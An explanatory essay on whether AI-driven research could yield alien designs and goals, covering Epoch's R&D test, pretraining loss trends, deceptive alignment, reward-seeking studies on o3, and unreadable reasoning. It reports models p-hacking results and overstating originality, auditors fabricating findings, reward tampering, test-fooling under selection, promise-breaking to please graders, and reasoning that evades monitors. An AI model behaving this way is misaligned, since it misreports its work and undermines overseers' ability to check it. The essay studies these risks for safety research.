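A larger search with the agents of 2026 might produce mostly repetition, judging by a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a way to train a finished language model further. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

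GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol would have scored 35% on a generous count, but its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. If repeated runs of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 will typically score 0.9 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results, and in their write-ups they overstated how original the methods were. A much larger search has many more chances to produce a lucky score, so every winner would need a separate check.

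Knowing about a method wasn't enough to implement it, so implementing ideas was a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. A very unusual idea would presumably be harder to implement, because the agent couldn't rely on memory.

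This is one task, and Owen and Bye note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The compute budget was also small. If each GPU performed $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 3,000 GPU-hours would come to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than half a percent of $10^{24}$.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The leading companies' own figures are mixed. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. A month later, its chief called AI's help a major factor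 in recent gains. The lab's position may have changed, or the two statements may refer to different things.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as the estimate from Google's data and 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which is a problem for any search that relies on agents to run long projects alone.

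METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's progress in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. But agents could double the pace of research by trying ordinary ideas more quickly, so the increase doesn't show how original their designs are.

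### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's published loss record has the same limitation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's base models, before any reinforcement learning, predict text from its own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like", and average the negative logarithms:

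$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A right token given a probability of 40% adds 0.92 to the loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. That improvement is like raising the typical probability of the right token from 37% to 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce a steady stream of new results on open mathematical problems when their score reached around 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

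METR's analysts noticed a sharp bend in the pretraining loss curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect a slowdown.

A new kind of training recipe, found with AI's help, could cause such a bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of human research all at once and used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The poster doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation. It fits the data fairly well, since the score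 hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

The bend could also be partly an artefact. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of better recipes from that of bigger runs.

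Loss also leaves out a large part of the training recipe. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's own curve, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A search could change a model a great deal during reinforcement learning without changing the loss curve.

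Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. But Pachocki also says modern AI rests on one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other methods harness the resulting intelligence. If the new algorithms are better ways to do the same thing, they could change capabilities a lot without changing the basic design much.

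### Why AI proofs can be stranger than AI designs

AI has already gone beyond known ideas in mathematics, so training on human work doesn't confine a language model to human ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

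These formal proofs have an advantage over AI designs because a program such as Lean can check every step and always gives the same verdict, whether or not the proof looks promising or anyone understands it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to 虎嗅网, far more than anyone could read carefully. A search with such a checker can safely keep a very strange idea and build on it.

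Nothing comparable exists for a training recipe. Its score varies with the random start, and a good result on a small network may not hold for a large one. Full-size tests are so expensive that a company can run only a few. An exact guarantee would have to be a statement like "networks trained by this rule on text from the web will predict new text this well", and nobody can define "text from the web" precisely enough to prove that.

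Agents could prove theorems about simpler cases and use them to guide the search. An agent that understands why a learning rule works could propose one that no small edit to an existing rule would produce, and it could draw on mathematics from outside AI. One of the agents that designed Context-First DeltaNet did a little of this when it applied ideas from adaptive filtering. But a theorem about a simpler case, like the one about Muon's effective rank, may not hold for a full-size network.

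Some parts of AI development have an exact test. For example, a program can check that a new method of matrix multiplication gives the right product, and AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications that was unlike anything people had found. Searches can therefore move furthest from human designs in low-level code and circuits. But the test is exact there because the output has to stay the same, so even the strangest of these designs doesn't change what the network learns, apart from the effects of rounding.

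## Would unfamiliar designs have unfamiliar goals?

A model's goals depend heavily on its rewards and training data, so an unfamiliar design doesn't automatically lead to unfamiliar goals. Researchers have changed models' goals a great deal without changing the architecture. A search would therefore alter goals most directly by choosing the rewards or generating the training environments. But the best measurements of goals come from models trained with recipes that people wrote, so any conclusion about recipes found by search is partly a guess.

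### How a search could change what a model pursues

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the reward matters. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour, with several different rewards. When the reward measured how alarming the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to pressure its targets into confessing. When the reward was yes-or-no, on targets with a planted behaviour, it became aggressive and manipulative. Then they had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. The best auditor trained this way ran controlled experiments, varying its scenarios to see how the target responded.

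Rosu and Wang noticed the first two problems and changed the reward. An automated search that ranked auditors by how alarming their findings were would have kept the first one.

Generated environments could have a similar effect by accident. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the model tamper with its own reward. Language models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A program that generates thousands of environments will presumably generate some with loopholes, and people can't check them all.

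The learning rule could also affect a system's goals, because a reward often fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and it ran past the coin when they moved it. Both goals earned the same reward in training, so something else in the recipe must determine which one the agent learns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives even less than its actions. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD and Muon can lead a network to rely on different clues in an image, so a machine-found rule might well teach an agent to run right where a standard rule would teach it to get the coin. However, their experiment tested digit recognition, not goals.

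Finally, the outer loop selects for anything that raises the score. Suppose a search compares two recipes on 100 programming tasks, and a model can fool the automatic tests on 10 of them. Recipe A's model solves 80 tasks properly. Recipe B's model solves 76 and fools the tests on another 8, so it scores 84 and the search keeps recipe B. This can happen even if neither recipe rewards cheating. Over many rounds, the search will favour any change to the recipe that makes models better at fooling those tests.

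Even without a search, however, an ordinary network with an ordinary learning rule can turn out very odd if its reward leaves enough behavior unspecified. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a toy project, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models had different characters. One model became a Party loyalist, another claimed human-like feelings, and another wrote word salad. Many of the models also said yes to almost any question, so their claims about themselves are weak evidence of what they would pursue.

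### Networks that search for themselves

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) developed a theory of how selection can produce unintended goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The theory is about a trained network that runs its own search while it works, comparing possible plans against an objective it represents internally. They call this network a mesa-optimizer, its objective the mesa-objective, and the objective people train it on the base objective. The theory is not about learned update rules like VeLO.

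Training can't set the mesa-objective directly. It favours networks that behave well on the training tasks, and many mesa-objectives lead to the same good behaviour on those tasks. Evolution is the usual analogy. It selected people for passing on their genes, and people ended up wanting food, sex and status, which now often lead them to do things that don't pass on their genes.

The most worrying case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. It needs three conditions:

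- The network's objective concerns what happens after the current training step.
- The network understands that training will change it if it scores badly.
- It expects this threat to end at some point.

A network like this has a reason to score well whatever its objective is, because scoring well protects that objective from being changed. Its score is therefore almost no evidence about the objective, which could be very strange. This is probably the best theoretical argument that a search could find alien goals without anyone noticing. It also applies to human-chosen recipes, but Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers more likely when the tasks are varied and the network can express many different algorithms. Clune's generated environments would provide the varied tasks, and a freer search space might provide such networks.

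One objection is that a strange objective adds an unnecessary step. A deceptive network has to reason from its objective to the need for a good score, whereas a reward-seeker, a model that works out what its grader will reward and acts on that, already aims for a good score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this argument and treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that selection favours. It also says such motives are far from certain to arise, since some training techniques can make the intended motive almost as successful.

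### Which traits spread in training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) predicts the spread of a trait with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Its main term is

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, $w$ is the weight that training gives that answer, the bars mean averages, and $\text{Cov}$ measures how far $w$ and $s$ rise and fall together. A second term covers changes that selection doesn't explain. Suppose a model writes four answers, two of which mention a grader. Training gives weights of 1.2 and 1.0 to the two that mention it, and 1.0 and 0.8 to the other two. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of answers that mention a grader rises from 50% to 55%.

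The trait can become more common without causing the reward, as long as it is correlated with something that does. For example, the model might mention graders when it is being careful, and be rewarded for the care. In a simulation that kept the reward the same throughout, traits correlated with reward became more common and those negatively correlated with it became rarer. The equation holds for any kind of selection, so it also applies to an outer loop that selects recipes. If recipes that produce grader-pleasing models tend to score well, the search will keep more of them, whatever the reason for their scores.

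How common a trait is at the start matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much one batch of reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is its average advantage in reward, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour in 20% of attempts gains ten times as much as one in 2%. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its later behaviour, but that the frequencies could change dramatically. Combining the starting frequency with the advantage gave better predictions. A search could therefore change a model's motives through the early training data as well as through the reward.

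### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring these pressures. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

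A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of $T$ attempts, divided equally among $n$ environments, and that practice in one environment is worth a fraction $c$ as much in any other. The practice that counts towards a habit in each environment is then

$$\frac{T}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)c\bigr)$$

The table uses a million attempts and invented values of $c$.

| Habit | 10 environments | 1,000 environments |
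|---|---|---|
| Asking what the grader wants ($c = 0.5$) | 550,000 | 500,500 |
| A trick for one kind of task ($c = 0.02$) | 118,000 | 20,980 |

With 10 environments, the general habit gets about 5 times as much useful practice as the trick, and with 1,000 it gets about 24 times as much.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more detailed toy model, reaches the same conclusion if thinking about reward helps on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as classifying every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward. Varied training should also strengthen useful general skills like this, so the prediction depends on whether reward-seeking gives a model an advantage that those skills don't.

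If the prediction is right, separate runs of a generating algorithm might produce the great diversity of minds that Clune describes, but with the same goal. Generated environments would make training far more varied, yet very different designs might all end up trying to please their graders. That goal would be familiar by then, though still a problem for the designers.

### Measuring what a model is after

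You can't tell from a high score whether a model is a reward-seeker. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A simple game agent with no concept of a reward can hack its reward by driving a boat in circles. A reward-seeker might decide not to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice. It then behaves exactly as the designers wanted, but it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

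In July 2026 researchers at Apollo and OpenAI published a way to tell the difference. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which say that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other copy on documents which say the reverse.
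3. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise.
4. Compare how often they break it.

The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
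|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. In similar tests on harmless matters, such as quotation mark style in code, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, its choices changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. OpenAI did not release these versions of the model.

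It isn't clear how general the result is. Meinke, who co-wrote the study, writes that models now seek reward "pretty convergently". But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The two models differ in too many ways for us to tell why the effect appeared in only one of them.

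People wrote the training recipes for o3 and Olmo, and the December framework is also about training as people now do it. The o3 result shows that longer training with the same method can change what a model pursues without changing its architecture. We can't infer from it what an architecture or learning rule found by automated search would do.

Researchers could test this by training a standard model and a machine-designed one on the same data and rewards until they scored equally well, then giving both the test with the invented documents. They would need several runs of each design, because Zhong's 60 runs differed even though their recipes were nearly identical. None of the work on automated design described so far includes such a comparison.

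### Would present alignment methods carry over?

Pope expects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to mostly work on evolved architectures, because it needs only the model's answers and a way to adjust its weights. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. A learned optimizer should be able to carry out this training too. It might need some retuning first, since the gradients in RLHF probably differ from those it learned on, but Pope considers this an ordinary engineering problem.

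This seems right about whether engineers could run the method, but the method might not produce the goals they want. Højmark and colleagues point out that training a reward-seeker not to misbehave may only teach it what graders reward in that situation. It would then behave well in similar situations but still be motivated by reward. RLHF has this weakness on a standard transformer, and a new architecture wouldn't remove it.

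Pope also argues that evolution's failure to make people care about spreading their genes is no reason to expect the same failure in AI. Evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its rewards, and people's values then developed from their experience. Gradient descent acts on values more directly, because it changes the network that holds them. But a search over training recipes is much more like evolution, because the outer loop chooses the learning rule and perhaps the rewards, and the network's goals develop in the inner loop. Pope's argument is therefore more reassuring about a search that changes only the architecture, with people choosing the final rewards, than about one that also chooses the rewards.

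Clune, who favours AI-generating algorithms, considers them more dangerous than building AI by hand because researchers would have less control over the resulting values. If a search copied the competition in nature, it could produce violence, jealousy and deception because they help agents win. These are ordinary human vices, so Clune's example of bad values is a familiar one. Some researchers might use such competition anyway if they thought it was the fastest route.

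Clune also worries that an experiment that had never achieved much might suddenly take off once the right ingredients came together, and that its creator might find out only afterwards. The resulting system would probably be a very large black box. Clune concedes that ordinary networks are already so hard to understand that this may make little difference, but still calls for safety research specifically on AI-generating algorithms. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe the underlying problem as a tension between control and creativity. People run an open-ended search because they can't predict what it will find, but that also makes it hard to rule out bad results in advance.

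### Reasoning that people can't read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Versions of o3, for example, sometimes stated openly that they were trying to satisfy a grader. But this check already misses some cases. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so the models took some of those actions without mentioning a grader.

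A different architecture could remove the text altogether. A standard language model chooses one token at a time, perhaps from a list of 100,000, so each choice carries at most about 17 bits. Its internal activity at each step might be a vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Feeding this vector back in as the next input could carry much more information between steps. In a standard transformer, internal activity passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of reasoning with more steps than the network has layers must go through the written text at some point. If vectors were fed back in, a long chain might never appear in words.

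A search that scores only final answers would not reward a model for passing on words instead of vectors. Engineers could forbid designs that pass on vectors, since they can tell from the code which a model uses, but they might lose some performance.

Keeping the text doesn't guarantee that people can read it, either. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) examined why models' written reasoning sometimes turns into strange or seemingly nonsensical language. Koller proved that rewarding only correct answers allows this drift to continue without limit, while training on example texts does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model had to learn reasoning it couldn't already do. Koller also proved that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect. Written reasoning may therefore be hardest to read on the new and difficult problems where developers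 especially want to check it.

If developers can't read the text, they have to look inside the network. Some tools for this, such as sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers, have worked on both transformers and Mamba. But researchers have to retrain these tools for each network, and methods that examine attention heads don't work on designs without them. A familiar pattern can also mislead researchers, as it did with the LSTM's number codes.

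All of those networks had human-designed architectures and learned from ordinary text. A network that reasoned in vectors would be harder to examine. Developers could train a classifier to detect the thought "the grader will check this", since they can write many examples of it. But, as with the questions about the Capture the Flag agents, they would miss any concept that people don't have.
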